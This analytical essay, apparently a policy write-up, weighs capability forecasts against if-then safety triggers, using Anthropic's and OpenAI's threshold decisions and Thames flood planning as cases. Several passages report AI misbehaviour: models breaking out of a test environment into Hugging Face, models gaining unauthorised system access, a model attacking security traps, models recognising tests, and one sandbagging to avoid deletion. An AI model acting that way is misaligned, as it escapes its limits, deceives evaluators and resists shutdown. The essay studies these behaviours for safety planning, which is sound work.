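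The two companies may simply have had different experiences, or they may measure progress differently. But the range in METR's estimate alone is wide enough to upset a schedule. An ability that was 24 months away at the old pace would arrive in about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice, and 8 months at three times. The 18-month safeguard would be ready just in time in the first case and ten months late in the last. If the acceleration compounds, the ability would arrive even sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year.

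### How long does a safeguard take?

A developer can use a capability forecast to decide when to start work on safeguards only if it also knows how long they will take. Few people seem to have published forecasts of how long AI safeguards take, and the available record is short.

Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and put them into use 20 months later, in May 2025. This is only a rough guide to the lead time, because the company changed the standard along the way and did not need the safeguards until it had a model that might call for them. Much of the work was done outside research, so the lead time also depended on many teams with other priorities. Once researchers had a filter that could catch dangerous requests, engineers had to build it into the systems that serve customers and keep it cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests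 it blocked, and with outside companies that host the models.

A developer can at least compare work of this sort with similar projects. In 2011, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 information technology projects and found that one in six had gone badly wrong, running over schedule by almost 70 percent on average. An 18-month security project that overran by that much would take more than 30 months. In Knight's terms, the chance of such a delay is closer to risk than to uncertainty, because developers can count past cases.

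There are no such cases for a safeguard that nobody has built. RAND's highest security standard, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state institutions from stealing a model, even when the theft is a top priority for them. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, but a developer can't derive a lead time for its schedule from that judgment. Spending more may not help without the government's involvement.

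In early 2026, Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching high thresholds within two years. People at the company generally understood its old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once they did. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have a similar effect.

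This is the best example of a forecast being useful to a safety plan. Neither estimate was precise, and the old policy did not clearly require all of SL5, but the gap was so large that better estimates would hardly have mattered. The forecast showed that Anthropic probably could not keep its promise without stopping, and it did so while the company could still choose what to do. Anthropic changed the promise, but it could also have used the forecast to argue for starting on security earlier or for government help.

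Tests take time too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. Trials with people in real laboratories give the best evidence but take much longer, and Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that its Superalignment programme, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve within four years the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to do much of the work. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

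The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But in May 2024, ten months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

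We can't tell whether four years was a good forecast, because the plan lost its leaders and resources long before the deadline. The date was always hard to defend, since nobody had solved a similar problem that could indicate how long this one would take. But the forecast also assumed that the team would have a certain amount of computing power, and OpenAI controlled whether it did.

OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even if it had delivered the chips, they would have become a smaller share of its total as it added more. If the total had grown fivefold, the same chips would have been only 4 percent of it. The promise also resembled the office manager's assurance that the staff would order lunch every day. If OpenAI had given the team control of the chips at the start, the team could have planned around them, as the cook plans around a month's payment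 in advance.

### A discovery moves a date

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had been planning to move their own systems "several years out" to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards based on different mathematics. Because of these findings, they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems sooner.

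They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding the methods. Neither company appears to have promised beforehand to switch early if a model made such a discovery, so this was not an if-then commitment. The discovery still acted as a trigger, because the companies changed the date in response to it.

If the companies can finish by the middle of 2027, the work never needed several years, and the original schedule mostly reflected how urgent they thought it was. An outsider who took that schedule as an estimate of lead time would have greatly overestimated the time needed. But the new date is still a forecast, and large software projects often run late.

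Anthropic and OpenAI could move quickly only because NIST, the US standards agency, had planned far ahead. NIST began seeking post-quantum cryptographic methods in 2016 because it expected that quantum computers might one day break the older ones, and it published the first finished standards in 2024. The weaknesses were found through AI instead, but the same safeguard works against them. If NIST had waited for proof that the older methods were failing, the companies would have had no finished standard to switch to.

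## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

An if-then commitment requires a developer to recognise a dangerous capability when it arrives. In the best-documented cases, the companies could not do this at first. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 each strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer show that a new model was below a threshold. OpenAI took another 25 days to conclude that its model had reached the threshold, and Anthropic still called its evidence ambiguous nine months after strengthening its safeguards.

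### Anthropic's weapons threshold

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, it explained that the policy also required them if it had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold.

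In early 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold not to need stronger protections. But the model had improved on proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for parts of the work of making a weapon, and the company thought a model might soon cross the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it therefore decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready early and expected to need time to fix their faults. The company needed only a rough forecast to make this decision, and could have waited under the policy's trigger alone.

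The next top model, Claude Opus 4, was clearly better at the proxy tasks, including those about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour also worried the experts who tried to get dangerous help from it, and some outside testers reported that it was different in kind from anything they had tested. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4 and kept the option of removing the new safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

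The main new safeguard was the set of classifiers. Anthropic sorted possible uses of its models into prohibited, clearly acceptable, and acceptable but close to dangerous, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. It mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past the defences for question after question. Its advisers had told it that making these weapons is a long process with many points of failure, so an attacker would need a model's help many times. A single fact that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, matters much less. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered all four kinds.

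Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were ten gigabytes a day, a thief who got past every other defence would need 100 days to copy them, and the company would have that long to notice. The real limits in 2025 were preliminary, and Anthropic hoped to lower them until nobody could take a whole model undetected.

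The safeguard's drawbacks seem to have been small. Anthropic reported that it moderately increased computing use and blocked some questions from legitimate users, and it exempted vetted organisations from some of the blocking. Anthropic did not report delaying Opus 4, and because it had started early, it never had to choose between the safeguard and the release.

An if-then commitment also requires the developer to know whether its safeguards are working. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had earlier failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic raised its past assessment of the chemical and biological risk, though to no higher than "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the report's disclosures alarming but credited the company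 for publishing them when it did not have to.

### Between "not shown to be safe" and "shown to be dangerous"

In February 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

Suppose, hypothetically, that every dangerous model passes a certain quick test, and so do half of the harmless ones. A model that fails must then be harmless. If the developer thought beforehand that a model had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and it passes, the chance rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33 percent. No responsible developer could dismiss that chance, but a sceptical rival or government could still say that the model is probably fine.

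A developer can still decide to strengthen its own safeguards whenever it cannot rule out the danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be striking enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we cannot rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for asking rivals to spend money.

Better evidence has to come from watching people try to do the work. The largest published study of this kind is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers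 switched off.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers used a harmless virus. For each task, participants received a goal and a list of available materials, some irrelevant, but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

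Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). We can learn little from this comparison because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. Subject experts and superforecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 27 and 12 percent. At the planned rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the study a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent and AI doubles it, the same chance would require roughly 350 people in each group.

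The smaller results lean towards AI being somewhat useful. In the group with models, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

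The models helped novices much less than their test scores suggested. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Unlike novices, the experts who write the questions in most benchmarks know what to ask.

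The trial could have underestimated the danger, because 40 percent of the people with AI access never uploaded an image to a model, and both models and users have improved since. It could also have overestimated the danger, because a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and combine the separate tasks into one project.

Anthropic has said that it supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results, but did not name the trial. It was probably the one by Hong and colleagues. They say their funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large study of the same kind that the two were funding together. Neither Anthropic nor the researchers appear to have confirmed the connection.

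Opus 4 was among the models that participants could use, so the trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision in May 2025. The trial did not show that the model was far below the threshold, because it did not rule out a 2.6-fold increase and the policy did not define "significantly" as a number. Someone who thought ASL-3 premature could still cite the main result, but Anthropic had to show that the model had not reached the threshold, so the result gave it no reason to switch the safeguards off. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them.

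### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic found it hard to test whether a model can do a researcher's job, even though this should be easier for an AI company than a test involving viruses. The company employs the researchers and can watch them use the model.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write an argument identifying the most immediate risks from models that pursue their own goals and explaining what the company had done about them.

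In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower level. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every later model that was clearly more capable, so it published one for Opus 4.6. As with ASL-3, it did much of what the threshold called for without concluding that the model had reached it. This is a sensible response to an unreliable test, although a company can also have worse reasons for not declaring that a model has reached a threshold.

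Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both levels with the single threshold based on replacing Anthropic's research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic counts the staff as replaceable even if the models would cost up to five times as much.

To meet the second condition, progress has to be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect. It also has to be twice as fast as the best rate the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. In April 2026, after readers found the original wording unclear, Anthropic specified that it meant the models' progress, not the researchers' productivity. If AI lets researchers design experiments twice as fast but the company has no more chips to run them on, the models may improve only a little faster.

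The new definition covers what is happening across the company rather than what one model can do. This may describe the danger better, but no test measures it directly. By August, according to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

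Anthropic then gave two different answers within two days about whether the threshold had been met. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, it concluded that the model did not meet the research threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly, citing METR's assessment from a few days before. METR's central estimate of the speed-up, about 1.9, was close to the threshold of 2, and its range extended well to either side. On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met. The two statements are compatible because the declaration rested on expected future models, but they would have confused anyone who took the trigger to be a fact about an existing model.

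Anthropic designed this threshold to match its definition of "highly capable" models, for which the policy requires outside experts to review the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic did not have to stop anything when a model reached the threshold. Williams and Freund explain that under the versions of the policy before 2026, the company would have had to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

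### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rule with the most severe consequences. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards for that level, which the 2025 document did not yet do.

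On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. Its staff had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

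The saturation problem arose almost at once in the further tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included information about these flaws, so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, OpenAI also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control.

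On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed there. The same announcement judged that Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release, with the model's most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

OpenAI therefore never halted Astra's development completely. While it was unsure whether Astra had reached the threshold, it paused the riskiest work and built protections, and by the time it was sure, it considered those protections sufficient. The rule arguably worked well, because it was meant to make the company do these things, and the company did most of them early. A stricter reader would object that OpenAI decided both when to declare the threshold reached and what protections would be enough, and made both decisions at the same time. Nothing public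 shows that OpenAI delayed its conclusion until the protections were ready, but an outsider could not have detected such a delay.

### How much of the slowdown came from the threshold?

The threshold was not the only reason for the slowdown. In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI has published accounts that separate the effects of the two events only partly:

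| What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use internet-connected tools | The incident |
| Paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | The incident, in its September account; both events, in its August account |
| Paused work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | The August 7 finding |
| Monitored all of Astra's work with tools, not just training and tests | The August 7 finding |
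| Held its largest planned training run until August 28 | Both events, and fast progress in its research |
| Began rewriting its framework | Models approaching or reaching the Critical levels |

The two-week pause was thus mainly a response to something that had gone wrong. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, but that it had underlined their urgency.

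We can't know how much OpenAI would have done about Astra if the incident had not happened three or four weeks earlier. The finding of August 7 would have called for stronger security anyway, but the incident gave the company a list of weaknesses to fix, and its engineers had already started. Astra was the first model rated Critical, the level that was supposed to mark where development itself becomes dangerous. The models in the incident, which caused the most serious harm so far, had not been rated Critical.

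OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave the conditions for restarting. Each type of work could resume once the company had moved it to an environment isolated from the internet and other internal systems, and safety work went first. The largest training run would wait until smaller runs and tests had provided evidence that the safeguards worked and the models behaved as intended. OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough. When it restarted the run on August 28, it reported that the new requirements were in place, and it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

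The new monitoring system uses detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This is a small if-then commitment, clearer than the framework's because it has a deadline and uncertain cases lead to a pause.

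OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored models. The figure varies widely between types of work and does not apply to the company's computing as a whole. OpenAI also described "great cost and delays" to its research, without giving amounts. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing used to investigate the incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that expense was unrelated to the threshold.

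As a result, OpenAI also decided to replace the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* noted that most of the framework dated from 2023, when the dangers it described were hypothetical. The framework barely covered how to protect a company from its own models during ordinary training, where OpenAI now thought much of the danger was. The trigger had given a useful warning years after it was written, but its instructions were out of date.

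### Why Anthropic did not pause

Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic published its August Risk Report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted that the report also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

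The companies' policies explain some of the difference. OpenAI's policy included a threshold for cyberattacks that required the company to halt. Anthropic's table did not include cyberattacks, and in February the company had dropped its promise to pause, though it clarified in April that it was still free to do so. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. The company argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

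Both companies could have been right, since they had different models and different safeguards. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than delay by a fixed amount. By that measure, a company whose safeguards were ready would have no reason to stop. But each company judged its readiness by its own standard, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models three months later.

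### Why the tests are getting weaker

A perfect score on a test shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not how much more it has. A developer can build a harder test, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. However, this requires fresh material, and a model may soon master the new test too. At the highest levels, the developer may have to rely on experts' judgment. Mowshowitz, who reads these documents closely, thinks that most threshold decisions are based on "vibes" but that most of them are good.

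In the biology tests for Mythos 5.2, teams of specialists used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the equivalent work with Opus 5.5. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model was below the threshold for new types of weapon, but asked what score would have put it above. The founders in the Italian trials had to write down in advance which result would make them change course. Without a score set in advance, a developer can decide after each modest increase that it is not quite enough.

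The novice trial shows how far slow studies can fall behind new models. Hong and colleagues started it on June 26, 2025 and published the results 237 days later, on February 18, 2026. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 89 days, the length of software tasks that models can complete would have grown about sixfold in that time. Models' biological skill may not grow as fast, but a developer using the trial to decide about a new model in February would have relied on evidence about much older ones. The companies released two new models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone, and the researchers added them to the trial.

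Models can also recognise tests, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A developer who only read what the model wrote would have missed most cases. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for the same awareness in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to affect a choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts from one behavioural audit, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic did not estimate whether this made the model look safer or less safe than it is, or by how much.

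The same doubt applies to part of OpenAI's case for releasing Astra. OpenAI set traps in difficult hacking tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, but part of the difference may be that it is better at spotting traps, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often it recognised them. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, so developers may find it harder to tell these explanations apart by reading a model's reasoning.

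Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, but a capability threshold depends on what they can do. A model that knows it is being tested cannot score higher than its ability allows, but it can score lower on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to protect itself. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can respond to sandbagging by finding a testing method that overcomes it or by assuming that the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate suggests. The second option is safer, but it would increase the number of models for which the company cannot rule out danger, and so would require expensive safeguards for some models that do not need them.

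## When does a trigger work better than a forecast?

A trigger works better than a forecast when a developer can measure the danger reliably and can build the safeguard after the warning but before the danger arrives. If the safeguard takes years to build, the developer can still use a trigger to decide when to stop, but waiting for the trigger before starting to build usually leaves too little time.

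Deciding when to start preparing is separate from deciding when to act, though people often expect one threshold to settle both. In the town's flood plan, the town shuts its gates when the river reaches four metres. It can't use that mark to decide when to order the gates, because the river can rise to four metres in a week and a foundry might need two years to make them.

### How much warning a trigger gives

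A simple model illustrates how much the two jobs can differ, though nobody can measure dangerous capability this neatly.

Suppose the capability of a developer's best model rises by g points a month. The developer sets its trigger M points below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, as a safety buffer. It tests every d months, and the tests may underestimate capability by up to e points. The safeguard takes L months to build, and the developer starts building it when a test first shows that a model has reached the trigger.

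In the worst case, the tests read low by the full e points, so they do not show the model at the trigger until it is e points past it. If the model gets that far just after a test, it gains another g × d points before the next one. It then gains g × L points while the developer builds the safeguard. The developer needs no pause if the buffer covers all of this:

M ≥ g(L + d) + e

If the buffer is too small, the developer has to pause for the number of missing points divided by g.

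Let g = 1, M = 6, d = 1 and e = 1. A filter that takes three months to build needs a buffer of 1 × (3 + 1) + 1, or 5. The developer has 6, so it can safely wait for the trigger. A security programme that takes 24 months needs a buffer of 26, so the developer would have to pause for 20 months. The trigger still prevents the developer from having a dangerous model without the security, but to avoid the pause, the work should have begun 20 months earlier.

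Even with the filter, a buffer that was large enough when the developer chose it may be too small a year later if progress speeds up. If g doubles to 2, the filter needs a buffer of 9 and the developer has to pause for 1.5 months.

Better tests help much more with quick safeguards than with slow ones. If the tests could read low by 3 points instead of 1, the filter would need a buffer of 7, and the developer would have to pause for a month. But even perfect, continuous tests would cut the pause for the security programme only from 20 months to 18, because nearly all of that pause comes from the lead time.

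A trigger doesn't work if the tests are very inaccurate. If scores could be 7 points too low, the developer might not see a model reach the trigger until two months after it had become dangerous. Sandbagging is such a serious problem for if-then commitments because a promise to pause doesn't help if the developer doesn't know it should pause.

The developer needs a buffer of only g × d + e, or 2 points in the original example, to stop in time. It needs 26 points to start the security programme in time. It could set two triggers, but the one for the security programme would need a test that could give useful evidence about a danger still 26 months away.

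### Starting on a forecast

A developer can instead count back from the date it expects the danger. Suppose the dangerous level is 40 points away and the developer forecasts progress of one point a month, so it expects the danger in month 40. It allows 24 months for the security programme and adds a ten-month buffer in case the forecast is wrong, so it starts in month 6 and finishes in month 30.

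The table compares this with waiting for the trigger. In both cases, the developer stops before the dangerous level if the security isn't ready.

| Actual progress, points a month | Danger arrives | Start on the forecast | Start at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Month 80 | Ready 50 months early | 15-month pause |
| 1 | Month 40 | Ready 10 months early | 20-month pause |
| 1.25 | Month 32 | Ready 2 months early | 21-month pause |
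| 2 | Month 20 | 10-month pause | 22.5-month pause |
| 4 | Month 10 | 20-month pause | 23.75-month pause |

A developer that acts on the forecast avoids a pause if the danger comes no more than ten months sooner than expected. Even if the forecast is very bad, the pause is shorter than if the developer had waited for the trigger. However, the developer may have the security years before it needs it, and that security may turn out to protect against the wrong kind of attack.

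The trigger works better for the three-month filter. With the same ten-month buffer, a forecast-based plan would start work on the filter in month 27. If progress were twice as fast as expected, the danger would arrive in month 20, before that work had begun. The developer would then have to pause for at least three months, compared with 1.5 months under the trigger. If progress were half as fast as expected, the developer would finish the filter 50 months early under the forecast-based plan, while the trigger would have let it wait.

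The right size for the forecast's buffer depends on how bad it is to have the safeguard too early compared with too late. Suppose a month of having it too early causes a loss of c, and a month of pause causes a loss of k. If p is the chance that the safeguard would otherwise be late, another month of buffer is worth adding as long as pk > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(c + k). If a month of pause is nine times as bad as a month of being early, the developer should keep adding months until the chance of being late falls to 10 percent.

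That calculation needs a probability, and a developer may have no good way to estimate one. Under the principle of affordable loss, it can start inexpensive work now without a forecast, provided it could pay for the whole safeguard, never need it, and be no worse off. This reasoning is easier to accept for a filter design that occupies two engineers than for security so strict that it slows down every researcher in the company.

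### The sixfold buffer

The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy is a real example, although the company later had trouble establishing it. The company measured the buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It promised to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

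A model that reached the trigger just after one test could therefore be up to four times past it by the next. That would leave a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, to cover test errors and any training that continued during testing. This is a reasonable margin for stopping in time if the tests are accurate.

Because the company scheduled its tests by effective compute instead of months, faster progress would automatically bring more frequent tests, but it would not necessarily make the safeguards quicker to build. If models improved each year as much as a ninefold scale-up would allow, a sixfold buffer would last just under ten months. The ASL-3 safeguards took 20 months from description to use. If Anthropic had waited for the trigger before starting on them, and the work had needed all 20 months, it would have faced a pause of about ten months even with perfect tests.

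In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it was already preparing the ASL-3 measures and predicted that they might become relevant "in the next year or two". It also promised to forecast, before each training run, how likely the new model was to reach the next safety level. These forecasts were non-binding and meant to inform executives and the board. So Anthropic used forecasts to decide when to start preparing, even though its policy did the most to popularise triggers.

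The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause in training or a long delay before a release, which is close to affordable-loss reasoning. A developer that can survive a ten-month pause can tolerate an error in its estimate of the date that is ten months larger than a developer that cannot.

A developer can also shorten a pause by putting a quick, rough safeguard in place while it builds a slower one. In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said that if it could not implement the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. In the model, this would cut the lead time from 24 months to perhaps three. It works only if the rough safeguard is good enough. Limiting a model to a few vetted customers might stop amateurs who want help with a weapon, but it would do little to stop a state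 from stealing the weights.

### Lessons from the Thames

Water planners have worked on this problem for longer than AI developers. In 1993 James Dewar and colleagues proposed that planners watch "signposts", facts that show whether a plan's assumptions still hold. In 2001 Warren Walker and colleagues added triggers, the values at which a planner should take an action chosen beforehand.

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues combined these ideas with maps of possible sequences of actions. The planner looks for the conditions under which the present measures will no longer be good enough, and estimates when those conditions might arise. A rough estimate, such as 50 years with a range of 40 to 60, is enough to compare sequences of actions.

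*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains how to find the last safe moment to decide. The planner starts from when the present measures will fail and subtracts the time needed to put the replacement in place. Ideally, a signal arrives before that moment. A weak signal might justify a study, and a strong one might justify construction.

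Causes tend to give earlier signals than effects. Global sea level gives a clearer early signal than sea level along the Dutch coast, which changes before flood damage does, but flood damage is more likely to convince people to act. Similarly, in AI, spending on computing power can give years of notice without showing that a model is dangerous, whereas a serious incident is convincing but comes late.

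The German development agency GIZ (2024) reports that a major change to London's flood defences on the Thames, for example, has a lead time of 20 to 30 years. Planners therefore can't wait until the water is nearly too high. Under the current schedule (Environment Agency, *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*), they must choose the next version of the barrier by 2040 so that it can be working by 2070, when they expect the existing one to stop giving enough protection.

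The dates come from forecasts, but the thresholds, such as an average of 50 closures of the barrier a year, do not. Builders have to finish the improvements before the water reaches such thresholds, and planners use sea-level projections to estimate when that will be (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021). If the projections change, the deadlines may move, but the required wall heights will stay the same.

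An AI developer could separate the two questions in the same way. It could decide what level of security a particular danger requires, and keep that requirement fixed while it revised its estimate of the date. Otherwise, it may be tempted to lower the requirement when the date moves closer.

Planners who start from thresholds also rely less on any single forecast. Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* describes how the Thames project first worked out how much extra water each part of the system could withstand, and only then consulted projections. At first it tested its plans against an extreme rise of 4.2 metres by 2100. Better modelling later reduced the extreme case to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 90 centimetres, but the recommendations for near-term decisions did not change. If the planners had started by designing one wall for one projected height,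 they might have had to start again.

But the planners did have to correct their schedule, because they had underestimated how long planning would take and misjudged when they would need some of the walls. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050. The deadline for choosing the next barrier moved from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. For the walls downstream, the agency raised its estimate of planning time from five years to between 10 and 15.

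The planners found these errors because they had scheduled reviews to look for them. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, they check a set of indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten. An AI developer would need such reviews every few months, but it has the same reason to check its lead times as well as its capability forecasts.

The agency also wants to secure land for a new barrier before anyone knows exactly where the barrier will go. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, including those it will never build. This costs money but shortens the work left after the choice.

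A developer can do the same with a slow safeguard. In the earlier model, a buffer of 6 is large enough for a lead time of four months. If the developer completes the design, hiring and purchasing in advance, which takes up 20 months of the security programme, it can leave the last four months until the trigger without risking a pause. It could lose what it spends on that preparation, but it knows roughly how much that is.

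The Thames plan is a good argument for this method but not yet much of a test of it, because the sea has not reached the main thresholds and there is no similar estuary under a different plan to compare it with. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, citing Dewar's remark that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Water levels are also easier to measure than AI capabilities, since an AI system may conceal its abilities during a test. And a new idea could make AI capabilities grow much faster within a year, which is not a risk with river levels.

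### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 percent

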